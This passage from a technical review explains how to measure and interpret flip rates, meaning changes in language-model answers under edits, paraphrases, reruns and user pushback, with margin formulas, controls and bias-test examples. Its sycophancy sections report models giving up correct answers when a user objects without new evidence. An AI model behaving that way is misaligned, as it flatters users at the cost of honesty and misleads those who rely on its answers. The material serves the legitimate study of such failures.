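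These percentages are better for comparing models than for judging how well any of them reasons. The grader was told to choose the lower score whenever it was unsure, while the models were told only to answer "carefully and directly", not to spell out each mechanism. The first half of the score also measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, and a clearly stated link can still be false. The ranking seems sound. Claude Sonnet 5 put the six models in the same order when it graded them, so GPT-5.5's first place wasn't due to having a related model as the judge.

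Models can overuse "it depends" as an answer, though it may be right when a question leaves out important facts. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (January 2026), models judged whether what-if claims were valid, invalid or conditional on something unstated. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92% of the time. It scored 20% on rejecting invalid claims, compared with 75% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo.

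Open-ended questions also require a model to decide which facts matter. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately. GPT-5, released in August 2025, identified the factor whose effect was in question with an F1 of 92 on short what-if questions in prose, but only 69 on questions about simulating code. So models can struggle to describe a program's causal structure even when they are given all the relevant code.

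### Whether the skill helps with self-explanation

Vashishtha and colleagues tested whether training on branching programs carried over to other programs and to word problems. They did not test whether this training improved a model's explanations of its own decisions, so any claim that it would is an inference.

There is reason to expect some benefit, because both tasks involve changing one thing, holding the rest fixed and predicting the result. Practice at working backward from an output might have helped with Ken's box of jelly beans, where the model could see the whole calculation. It would probably help less with a model's own labels, which come with no code to read.

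Two models were evaluated on both this test and the smallest-edit test of Mayne and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen beat Llama 3.3 on all four types of program, with scores of 69% to 22% on short branches and 63% to 4% on while-loops. Neither model was consistently better at minimal edits. Llama's were valid more often on income, and Qwen's on house prices and heart disease. In the experiments of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, where edits could be any size, Llama had the higher validity on all six datasets. Qwen's large advantage on programs didn't come with a large advantage in self-explanation, though two models are too few to rule out a link.

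Training on self-prediction is a more direct way to improve self-explanation, but the gains don't always carry over to other kinds of questions. *Would this change your answer?* cites a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. The paper's own training used a wide variety of real conversations, and its gains carried over better. If the variety of the training data matters this much between two forms of self-prediction, a model trained only on short Python functions may get little better at explaining itself. Running the smallest-edit test on the Qwen models before and after their reinforcement learning would show whether this is true of them.

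## Flip rate and distance from the boundary

A flip rate is easy to measure because it requires only the model's labels before and after a change. A high rate can indicate that most inputs are close to the decision boundary, but its meaning depends on which of three different measurements the term refers to, and it isn't always a bad result.

### Success, instability and surrender

In research on counterfactual explanations, such as *iFlip*, a flip is a success and the ideal rate is 100%.

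In robustness research, a flip is an error because the edits should not change the answer. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents and apostrophes from French questions or added typing errors. In one example, Qwen3-14B correctly calculated that 30,000 divided by 10 and by 10 again is 300. It gave the same answer when a few accents were missing, but a wrong one when more were removed. Across six models, the heavier edits lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. The flip rate can be higher than this drop, because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong when accuracy is calculated.

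Researchers who study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with its user, count how often a model changes its answer after the user disagrees. Whether a flip is good depends on who was right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and changes 20 answers when the user objects, for a flip rate of 20%. Its accuracy rises to 100% if it corrects its 20 mistakes, but falls to 60% if it abandons 20 correct answers.

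Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore count two kinds of flip separately: giving up a correct answer when the user has offered no new information, and correcting a wrong answer after receiving evidence. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses four rates, which also take into account whether the user's opinion was correct. The balance between good and bad flips can depend on the length of the reply. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction when a model can't finish its reasoning. When the model has enough room, suppressing one no longer suppresses the other, and self-correction becomes the larger effect.

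Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that pushback from a user can affect two models from the same company differently. On arithmetic questions, the user said fairly confidently that the model's answer was wrong. This made Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandon wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Most of the effect on Sonnet came from replies that reworked the calculation, and most of the effect on Haiku came from replies that showed no work.

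### What a flip rate measures

An edit flips a label if it pushes the decision margin toward the boundary by more than the margin's size. Suppose that edits of some kind, such as rewordings, change an input's margin m by a random amount. If the changes follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, or spread, of s, the chance of a flip is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table gives the chance at several distances from the boundary.

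| Size of the margin, in spreads | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

In the heart-disease example, the margin was about 2.2 at a blood pressure of 135 and 0.08 at 126. If rewording the record shifts the margin with a standard deviation of 1, the label will flip about 1% of the time at 135 and 47% of the time at 126.

The expected flip rate for a set of inputs is the average of their individual chances of flipping, and very different sets can have the same average. Suppose every input to model A has a margin of exactly one spread, which gives each a 15.9% chance of flipping. The expected flip rate is then also 15.9%. For model B, suppose 31.7% of inputs are right on the boundary and the rest are very far from it. Half of the inputs on the boundary flip and almost none of the others do, so the flip rate is again 15.9%. More than two-thirds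 of model B's labels are very unlikely to flip when the input is reworded, while any of model A's could.

The formula also depends only on the ratio of m to s, so a model whose margins are ten times as large as model A's, but shift ten times as far under rewording, will have the same 15.9% flip rate. Even a complete list of margins, let alone a single average, wouldn't show where the boundary runs, because two models could have identical margins for the same patients while one relies on blood pressure and the other on cholesterol.

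Repeated tests of one input preserve more information. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a version of the formula in reverse. They add normal noise with standard deviation σ to an input many times and take the most common label as the classifier's answer. With two labels, if a share p of the noisy copies get that label, the answer is guaranteed to stay the same for any change to the input smaller than

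R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

If 84.1% of the copies agree, R equals σ. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original classifier, and assumes the worst case, a flat boundary. It also requires numerical inputs, such as pixel values, because normally distributed noise cannot be added to a word.

For small edits, the average over many inputs does measure something specific. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives the approximation

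flip rate ≈ ρ × (average size of the margin shift) / 2,

where ρ is the density of margins at zero, meaning the share of cases per unit of margin right next to the boundary. The division by 2 is there because about half of the shifts go away from the boundary. If ρ is 10% per unit and the average shift is 0.4, about 2% of labels will flip. The flip rate then shows how crowded the boundary is, but nothing about inputs farther away.

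Felicio tested this on models compressed to save memory, counting changes in the most probable next token. For each of five text collections, the median ratio of observed to predicted flips was between 0.93 and 1.09. Prompt edits may behave differently because they can shift margins mostly in one direction.

### Why small changes flip small margins

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, proved a limit that holds even if the noise isn't normal. A classifier calculates a raw score for each label, and the margin is the gap between the top two scores. If an edit flips the label, the original margin was at most √2 times the size of the change in the scores, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, if an edit lowers one score by 0.4 and raises another by 0.3, the size of the change is 0.5,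 and the label can't flip unless the margin was 0.71 or less.

Flips cluster near the boundary most clearly when the input isn't edited. Servers often process several requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), moving from single inputs to batches of 32 changed 62 of 32,640 next-token choices by a small Qwen model. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices with the narrowest margin between the top two tokens. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) similarly concludes that when a model runs at a different numerical precision, the chance of a flip depends mainly on how many margins are smaller than the noise.

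Complete answers show the same pattern. Yu and colleagues found that most flips from right to wrong occurred in the quarter of inputs with the smallest margins. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' answers. Rerunning the judge with identical instructions changed the outcome for 43% of prompts that had been tied in a separate run, but for about 5% of those with the two largest margins. Of 496 prompts, 162 kept the same outcome under all seven alternative sets of instructions, and 30 changed under all seven. This uneven spread looks more like model B than model A.

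If flips mostly reflect small margins, someone who can measure the margin directly may not need to count flips. Kalita and Singh tested this on image classifiers by making six mild changes to the images, such as blurring and slight rotation. On ordinary images, a score based on these tests was worse at detecting errors than the probability of the top label. For one group of classifiers, it also took 8 to 15 times as much computing. The tests did better when the model's confidence had been distorted, as with images altered to cause misclassification. When a model's margins aren't available, flips may be the only evidence of how small they are.

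### When irrelevant text moves the boundary

The normal-noise formula assumes that edits raise the margin as often as they lower it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, found a case in which they mostly lower it. They asked four small open models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an irrelevant passage of text. A positive margin means "yes". If the margin is m₀ without the passage, the margin with it is roughly

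m ≈ a·m₀ + b.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, on questions about whether an object appears in a picture, the line had a = 0.55 and b = −1.05 and accounted for 90% of the variation in the new margins. The table applies it to four starting margins.

| Margin without the text | Margin with the text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.60 | stays "yes" |
| 1.91 | 0.00 | "yes" becomes a tie |
| 1.00 | −0.50 | "yes" becomes "no" |
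| −1.00 | −1.60 | stays "no" |

The new margin is zero when m₀ = −b/a = 1.91, so the text has in effect moved the boundary from 0 to 1.91. A "yes" with an original margin below 1.91 will usually become "no". Some of these answers were fairly firm, since at a margin of 1.91 "yes" is nearly seven times as probable as "no".

Wang and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from the way a model divides its attention among the parts of its input. If the added text takes a share 1 − a of the attention, the new margin is a weighted average:

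m ≈ a·m₀ + (1 − a)·m_text.

With LLaVA's numbers, the text has a weight of 0.45 and a margin of −1.05/0.45, or about −2.3, so it acts as if it were evidence for "no". The paper presents this as a simplified account, not a full causal explanation.

In all the models and on all four benchmarks, flip rates fell as the original margin grew. Most of LLaVA's flips came from a predictable shift that is easy to correct, which the flip rate alone couldn't have shown. When Wang and colleagues estimated a and b from one set of questions and reversed the shift on another, the model's flip rate fell from 16.6% to 6.1%. Its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 84.6%, close to the 86.1% it had without the text.

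The size of the effect depended heavily on how the irrelevant text was presented. On one benchmark, the text changed 4.3% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL's answers when it simply followed the question, and 42% when the prompt introduced it as a caption "possibly related" to the image.

### Flips far from the boundary

Pushback from a user can change even answers that a model otherwise gives every time. Huang and Zhang measured this with their SycoLens method in about 760,000 controlled replays with eleven frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contains a question, an answer the model has already given, one line from the user, and a request to answer again. A matched replay omits the user's line. The effect of the line is the difference between the two flip rates.

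Most of the questions asked whether the narrator of a short moral story had done something wrong. Huang and Zhang estimated closeness to the boundary by having the model judge each story 21 times. If a share p of the judgments are "wrong", closeness is

u = 1 − |2p − 1|.

The measure is 0 when all 21 judgments agree and approaches 1 as the split becomes more even. A story counted as near the boundary if at least four of the 21 judgments differed from the majority.

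A fairly confident opposing opinion from the user had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on stories near the boundary than on stories where all 21 judgments agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten stories near the boundary, compared with 25.5 on all 240. Closeness alone wasn't enough to cause flips, since Claude Opus 5 didn't change its answers even when its own judgments had been divided.

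Yet the ten stories near Sonnet 5's boundary contributed only 10/240 × 92, or about 4 points, to its total of 25.5. Its judgments had all agreed on far more stories, and the user's opinion still had an effect of 17.5 points on these. For the three models most affected by the opinion, such stories made up 175 to 223 of the 240 and accounted for about half the total effect. In one such story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable all 21 times, but called it wrong after the user disagreed.

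Two things could explain flips like this. First, a model that gives the same judgment 21 times might still give the other answer up to 13% of the time, as Huang and Zhang note. A 13% chance corresponds to a margin of about 1.9, which a shift as large as the one Wang and colleagues measured could overcome. Second, an opposing opinion favors a particular answer, unlike a small random disturbance, and a strong enough push can move an input across the boundary from far away.

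Distance also fails to explain why different kinds of pushback affected different models. The opposing opinion had an effect of 38 points on GPT-5 mini, while a mild challenge that didn't state an opinion had an effect of 5. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. The average correlation between the models' rankings under the two kinds of pushback was almost exactly zero, although the rankings agreed more when the models had to answer yes or no. If distance alone determined the effect, the models most affected by one kind would also have been the most affected by the other. A flip rate under pushback therefore depends on both a model's distance from its boundary and its response to that kind of pressure.

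### Flip rate as a curve

Measuring the flip rate at several edit strengths can reveal differences that don't show up in a single rate. Here is how models A and B compare when the spread of the margin shifts is halved or doubled.

| Spread of the margin shifts | Model A flips | Model B flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 15.9% |

Model A's flip rate rises because stronger edits move more of its inputs across the boundary. Model B's stays the same because the inputs on the boundary already flip half the time and the others are too far from it for the stronger edits to flip. With exact flip rates at every edit strength, one could in principle work out how many inputs have margins of each size.

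Real edits have no obvious scale of strength. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate them from 0 to 3. A 0 means that the edit, such as a paraphrase, shouldn't affect the reasoning. A 3 means that it clearly shifts support to another of the available answers. The flip rate at strength s is

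FR(s) = edits of strength s that change the answer / all edits of strength s.

A good model should have a high FR(3) and a low FR(0). The scale therefore combines two of the uses of "flip rate", as a measure of success at FR(3) and of instability at FR(0).

Gemini's ratings of edited questions had a correlation of 0.89 with a human annotator's ratings, but almost no correlation with a standard measure of how much an edit changes a text's meaning. An edit can change the meaning a lot without affecting the answer, for example by calling bacon a vegetable when the question doesn't depend on what bacon is.

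Le and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They edited either the question or the reasoning the model had written before answering. Stronger edits generally caused more flips. Editing the question gave nearly all the models a high FR(3), but FR(0) was often above 20%, which means many answers changed when they shouldn't have. Editing the reasoning had much less effect. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on science questions, FR(3) was 84% for edited questions and 29% for edited reasoning.

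The ratings also cast doubt on some earlier results, because more than half of the edited reasoning steps in an existing dataset scored only 0 or 1. A model that keeps its answer after such an edit may be behaving correctly, even if experimenters count this as evidence that its stated reasoning doesn't matter.

Le and colleagues summarize each model by subtracting FR(0) from FR(3). This loses information, since rates of 90% and 40% give the same result as rates of 50% and 0%. The 0-to-3 scale rates how much an edit should matter to a careful reader, not how far it moves the model's margin, so the curve can't show how the margins are distributed.

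### Measuring the boundary directly

With access to a model's probabilities, researchers can measure closeness to the boundary without flipping anything. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, extend the decision margin from fixed labels to free text. For an input x, they take the two replies y₁ and y₂ that the model is most likely to write and calculate

D(x) = (log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x))².

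The boundary is wherever D is zero, so the two replies are equally likely there. With two labels, D is the square of the decision margin, so the heart patient's D would be about 4.8 at a blood pressure of 135 and 0.006 at 126.

A model has too many possible replies to check them all, so Liang and colleagues sample K replies and use the two most likely of them. They prove that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K. In tests on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, 10,000 samples per input kept the error in D below 64 with 90% confidence. An error near that limit is still large close to the boundary. If the true value is 64 and the estimate is zero, one reply is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as the other, but they appear equally likely.

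The definition also treats any two different texts as different decisions. If a model is equally likely to write "high risk" and "the risk is high", the input counts as on the boundary, although both replies give the same label. Liang and colleagues mapped the surface by estimating values between the inputs they had tested. In areas with few inputs, some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a squared quantity.

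Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, measure stability inside the model instead. Just before choosing a token, a language model holds a list of numbers called a hidden state, from which it calculates the probability of every possible next token. Their Token Constraint Bound estimates how much the hidden state can change before those probabilities change by more than a chosen amount ε:

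δ = ε / ‖J‖.

Here ‖J‖ measures how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the hidden state. A larger δ means the probabilities are more stable.

δ differs somewhat from the distance to a flip. If a model spreads its probability thinly over a thousand tokens, δ can be large because a small disturbance changes each probability very little. But the leading token is barely ahead, so another could easily overtake it. Across 309 varied prompts, δ had a correlation of −0.40 with the gap between the raw scores of the top two tokens. Across 360 prompts on which the model was confident, the correlation was 0.62. The bound is therefore a better guide to flips when one answer dominates.

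Stability doesn't imply correctness either. When Liu and colleagues added the clarification "7 days" to one grade-school mathematics problem, accuracy fell from 100% to zero while δ rose from 8 to 47, meaning that the model's wrong answer was more stable than its earlier correct one.

Like the decision margin, neither D nor δ gives a patient's distance from the boundary in points of blood pressure.

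## Controls: what a flip can be attributed to

If a label flips after an edit, the edit moved the input across the decision boundary, but perhaps not for the reason the experimenter had in mind. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 multiple-choice diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They left out questions in which gender mattered medically. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained to reason changed its answer to 14.9% of the 919 questions.

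This figure alone doesn't show that the model is biased, because Qwen also changed 14.1% of its answers when the gender stayed the same and another model reworded one sentence of each question. The two rates differ by about seven questions out of 919, which could easily be chance. A 70-billion-parameter Llama changed 7.4% of its answers when the gender changed and 6.0% when only the wording did. That difference was statistically significant, but the 7.4% alone would greatly overstate the effect of gender.

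### What else an edit changes

Changing a patient's gender in a prompt requires changing its wording, and any change in wording can shift the decision margin. One patient in the experiments gives her age and sex as "28F", and changing this to "28M" alters one token out of 58. The matching control changes the description of an ache from "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense", which also alters one token but leaves the patient's gender and symptoms unchanged.

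There are also many ways to state the same fact. "28F", "a woman" and "she" all give a patient's gender. If a model responds to them differently, the measured effect of gender depends on which one the experimenter chose. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they ask how losing weight affects health, because diet, surgery and illness all reduce weight but have different effects.

A larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because every flip adds to the flip rate, whatever caused it.

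The amount of rewording also affects how often answers flip. Yang and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whether patients could manage their problems at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. A fair control therefore has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts at each paraphrase, aiming to match the share of changed tokens to within half a percentage point.

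Newer models still change some of their answers when questions are reworded. On saillab's *PSF-Med* (2026), a leaderboard for models that answer questions about medical images, the leading models typically change their answers on about one in ten of the hardest pairs of paraphrased questions.

The same control would help with self-generated counterfactual explanations. In the earlier résumé example, Llama 2 changed its answer after replacing a biology degree with one in computer science. Rewording the résumé by the same amount without changing the degree would test whether the degree made the difference.

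### Testing the difference

The proposed test uses three versions of each prompt: the original, the targeted edit and the paraphrase. To compare flip rates, the experimenters draw 919 questions at random from the original 919, allowing repeats, and subtract the paraphrase flip rate from the gender flip rate. They do this 10,000 times. For Qwen, the difference was zero or negative in 27% of the samples, far above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

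Flip rates are a blunt measure for this purpose because they count only changes that cross the boundary. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the label stays the same and the flip rate misses the change. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities for each prompt directly. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

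where P and Q are the probabilities of each answer before and after the edit, M is the average of the two, and the sums run over the possible answers. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives a JSD of 0.021. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 flips the label but gives a JSD of only 0.001.

In simulations with known effects, the JSD reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed. The gap was widest when a model gave nearly everyone the same answer, since few of its labels were close enough to the boundary to flip. But the JSD requires access to the model's probabilities, and it doesn't show which answer became more likely.

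They used regression to estimate the direction and average size of an edit's effect on the margin. Two Qwen3 models read professional biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female moved the 32-billion-parameter model's margin about 0.5 toward "nurse". The margins had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. The gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more labels than paraphrasing did, so someone who looked only at flips might have called the model unbiased.

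They also checked that the test could find an obvious effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller Llama's answers and 96% of the larger one's. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect.

### Which bias findings survive

Yang and colleagues applied their test to four datasets that researchers use to study bias.

| Dataset | Possible bias | Models tested | Result of the comparison with paraphrasing |
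|---|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb | Gender and writing style affect medical advice | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | 5 of 120 tests significant, none of them for gender |
| DiscrimEval | Age, race and gender affect decisions such as loans | Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | None of 14 demographic changes significant |
| Q-Pain | Race and gender affect pain treatment | GPT-2 Large | 5 of 28 group differences significant, 4 of them alongside a significant paraphrase effect |
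| Bias in Bios | Gender affects the guessed occupation | Qwen3, 8B and 32B | Clear effect of gender |

All five significant MedPerturb results came from adding colorful language, such as exclamations and the word "really", to the smaller model's prompts. When the question was whether patients could manage at home, this produced a flip rate 17 percentage points higher than paraphrasing did. The paraphrases matched to the longest rewrites changed less text than those rewrites did, so the true difference may be somewhat smaller.

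The DiscrimEval result is weaker evidence against bias than it looks. Describing an applicant as Black instead of white moved the larger Llama's margin toward "yes" by an average of 1.00, but the test compared only the size of the changes, not their direction. Suppose paraphrasing raises the margin by 1 in half of the cases and lowers it by 1 in the rest, while changing the race raises it by 1 every time. The changes are equally large, but only the change of race consistently favors one group. Comparing the average shifts, with their signs kept, could detect this.

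The Q-Pain comparison has a different weakness, which is that a change of race and a paraphrase can each have a significant effect without the effects being equal. The experimenters used regression to compare some effects directly and found no significant effect of race beyond that of a matched paraphrase. But they compared only Black men with white men and Asian men with white men, and none of the five significant differences involved either pair.

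The medical experiments also used only 100 patient descriptions from MedPerturb and 50 from Q-Pain. Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, which would make real bias harder to detect. Failing this test therefore leaves a result uncertain but doesn't refute it.

*Compared to What?* argues that tests of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful need the same kind of baseline, but it doesn't rerun any of them. Large effects would probably exceed such a baseline. In one of the hint experiments described earlier, the hint changed about half of the model's answers, far more than paraphrasing did here. A hint that changed 5% of answers would need a control, such as an irrelevant line of similar length.

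### Running the same input again

Some labels flip even when nobody edits the input. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of 14 models on the same 294 queries. Of the 4,116 results, 221 (5.4%) changed between runs, although a change of configuration may account for some of this. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32 (11%). If an edit were followed by flips in 10% of each model's results, the edit would almost certainly be the cause for Gemini, but random variation alone could explain the flips for DeepSeek.

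Besides random word choice, the order in which a server receives requests can change a model's answer. In *Exact on Paper* (2026), sending the same requests in a different order changed whether the answer was correct on about 6% of the competition mathematics problems in MATH500 and 0.3 to 0.4% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. Mathematics solutions are long, so a tiny numerical difference near the start has more chances to affect the final answer.

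In the same experiments, storing the model's weights less precisely gave flip rates of 7.1% on MATH500 and 2.6% on MMLU. The MMLU result is much better evidence that the lower precision affected the answers, because its flip rate is at least six times the rate from reordering the requests. On MATH500, reordering flips nearly as many answers as the lower precision does.

Experimenters can sometimes remove this variation. In *Exact on Paper*, repeated runs produced identical text for all 3,380 questions when the software made each calculation independent of the other requests in its batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* ran every input alone twice before testing the effect of batching, and found no flips between the two runs. SycoLens uses matched replays without the user's objection for a similar purpose.

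Two free-text answers can differ in wording without differing in substance, so counting changed answers isn't enough. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, collect several replies to the original prompt and several to the edited one. They compare how similar the replies to the original prompt are to one another with how similar they are to the replies to the edited prompt. They then shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate the difference. If shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the original difference, the edit probably had an effect.

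Repeating the original prompt can't replace a paraphrase control. Yang and colleagues tried both on MedPerturb, drawing ten answers to every prompt. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had an effect larger than random variation, but 12 of those effects were not significantly larger than the effect of paraphrasing. Some of the difference may arise because the two tests used different measures. Still, an edit can change a model's answers by more than random variation for reasons unrelated to gender or race.

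### Reporting accuracy beside flips

Two models can have the same flip rate but lose different amounts of accuracy. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, added a false health claim to 300 questions and told the models that evidence didn't support the claim. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers. Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 percentage points and GPT-4.1 nano's by 8.

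The totals don't establish their conclusion that GPT-4.1 nano abandoned more correct answers while Qwen more often swapped one wrong answer for another. Each model changed about 58 answers, and Qwen ended up with 18 fewer correct ones. It might have lost 18 correct answers and changed 40 wrong ones to other wrong ones, or lost 38 and gained 20. GPT-4.1 nano ended up with 24 fewer, so it might have lost anywhere from 24 to 41. Reporting each kind of flip separately would show whether the conclusion is right. The accuracy gap is also only six questions, which could be chance.

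Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. Qwen's accuracy at judging whether tweets supported COVID-19 vaccines fell by 19 points, while its accuracy on MedQA rose by 2 points.

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) count a flip only when a correct answer becomes wrong. They report that changing names or number formats in grade-school mathematics problems flipped 28.8 to 45.1% of answers, depending on the model. These rates leave out wrong answers that became correct, so they don't measure the net change in accuracy and aren't comparable with the rates of Zhao and Yang, who count every change.

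Accuracy can also limit the flip rate. Suppose an experimenter puts the options of each multiple-choice question in K different orders and counts a flip if the model's choice ever changes. Only one option is right, so every flipped question has at least one wrong answer. If the average accuracy is A, the flip rate can't exceed K(1 − A). With four orders and 95% accuracy, the limit is 20%. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found a strong negative association between flip rate and accuracy, even when the two were measured on different questions or orders. A low flip rate may therefore just mean that the model knows the answers.

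### Flips that should happen and don't

A model that ignored the records and labelled every heart patient "high risk" would have a flip rate of zero. A low flip rate is therefore reassuring only if the edits shouldn't change the answer.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models 50 LeetCode problems. In one set of prompts, they reversed the task by changing a word, such as "max" to "min", and ran the models' programs on the original problem's tests. A program that still passed had probably solved the old problem. Only 54% of the programs failed, which they counted as a reaction to the change. In another set, they gradually deleted text and report that 85% of programs still passed after 90% of the prompt was gone.

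Both figures are rough. The 54% covers prompts with up to ten successive word changes, and more programs failed as the changes accumulated, so the share that reacted to a single change was probably lower. Some of those failures were ordinary mistakes, since the models failed 8 to 15% of the unedited problems. The paper describes the 85% as an average over the deletion steps. According to its methods section, each step deletes 10% of the remaining text, which would leave about 35% of the prompt after ten steps.

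The models seem to have recognized familiar problems and written the usual solution. When the experimenters replaced the descriptive function name with a neutral one, the typical pass rate on reversed tasks fell from 46% to 34%, so more programs reflected the reversal. One problem is to count the segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. When the experimenters replaced "characters" with "phonemes" (units of sound), every model still wrote a program that split the text at spaces.

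*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) set out the underlying idea five years earlier. A contrast set is a test example plus similar versions that experts wrote, usually to change the correct answer. Adversarial examples instead change a model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it answers the original and every edited version correctly, so it can't succeed by always changing its answer or by never changing it.

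A BERT classifier labelled 93.8% of the original film reviews and 84.2% of the edited versions correctly, but got both right in only 77.8% of the pairs. The edited reviews weren't unusually hard, since people scored about 94% on both versions. On a task of checking a sentence against two photographs, another model scored 76.4% on the originals but got every example right in only 30.1% of the sets. Gardner and colleagues point out that failing a contrast set shows that a model's decision boundary is wrong near that example, but passing doesn't show that it is right, because nobody can test every nearby input.

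Similar differences between models appear in clinical tests. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) altered cancer cases in ways that should change the treatment, such as by reversing a biomarker result. When two systems had nearly the same score on a standard rubric, one could update its recommendations while the other repeated them.

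Experimenters can also test whether a model uses its input by corrupting that input. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers in 138 tables that GPT-5 mini had to classify. Accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of them. The model tended to be less accurate on the other 89 even before noise was added, which suggests that it made little use of their numbers. They propose treating a lack of response to noise as a warning sign before relying on a model's labels.

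### Who decides whether the label flipped

A flip rate also depends on which model assigns the labels. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues had five models edit texts so that the correct label would change, then compared the labels from 15 judge models with those from 90 people. The table gives flip rates, in percent, for samples of 45 edits by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

| Judge | News | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
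|---|---|---|---|
| The same Qwen model | 58 | 93 | 84 |
| Phi-4 | 71 | 93 | 87 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the task | 27 | 87 | 73 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the task | 27 | 87 | 58 |
| People | 84 | 58 | 100 |

The same news edits look mostly successful or mostly unsuccessful depending on the judge. BERT was the most accurate judge on ordinary news articles, but its verdicts on the edited ones were among the furthest from people's. Across the experiments, even the best judge differed from people by an average of 23 percentage points.

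Human judgments aren't a perfect standard either. People judged that every sampled edit to a sentence pair had changed the label, whichever model wrote it, and Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords influenced the judges. Some edits also have no clear label, such as one that turned a baseball report into a story in which a pitcher "struck out 14 deals" and his team ended a losing streak in the stock market.

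Another problem is that the formula compares the judge's label for the edited text with the correct label of the original. If a judge mislabels 20% of articles, the formula gives a flip rate of 20% even when nobody has edited them. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) avoids this by comparing each judge's decision on an altered text with its own decision on the unaltered one, which measures the judge's stability but not its accuracy.

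A self-generated counterfactual explanation has to be tested on the model that made the original decision, not on a separate classifier like the one in iFlip. People can judge whether the edit changes the correct label, which matters if the edited text will become training data.

### What to report with a flip rate

A reader can interpret a flip rate if the report states:

- what the edit changed, how much of the text it altered, and whether the correct answer should have changed
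- which model or person labelled each version, and whether the labelling took place in a fresh context
- whether a flip means any change of label, a change to a chosen target or only a change from right to wrong, and how unusable replies were counted
- how often the label changed when the same input was run again with the same settings
- how often it changed after a paraphrase that altered about as much text
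- accuracy before and after the edit, with the number of flips in each direction
- the number of inputs and the margin of error
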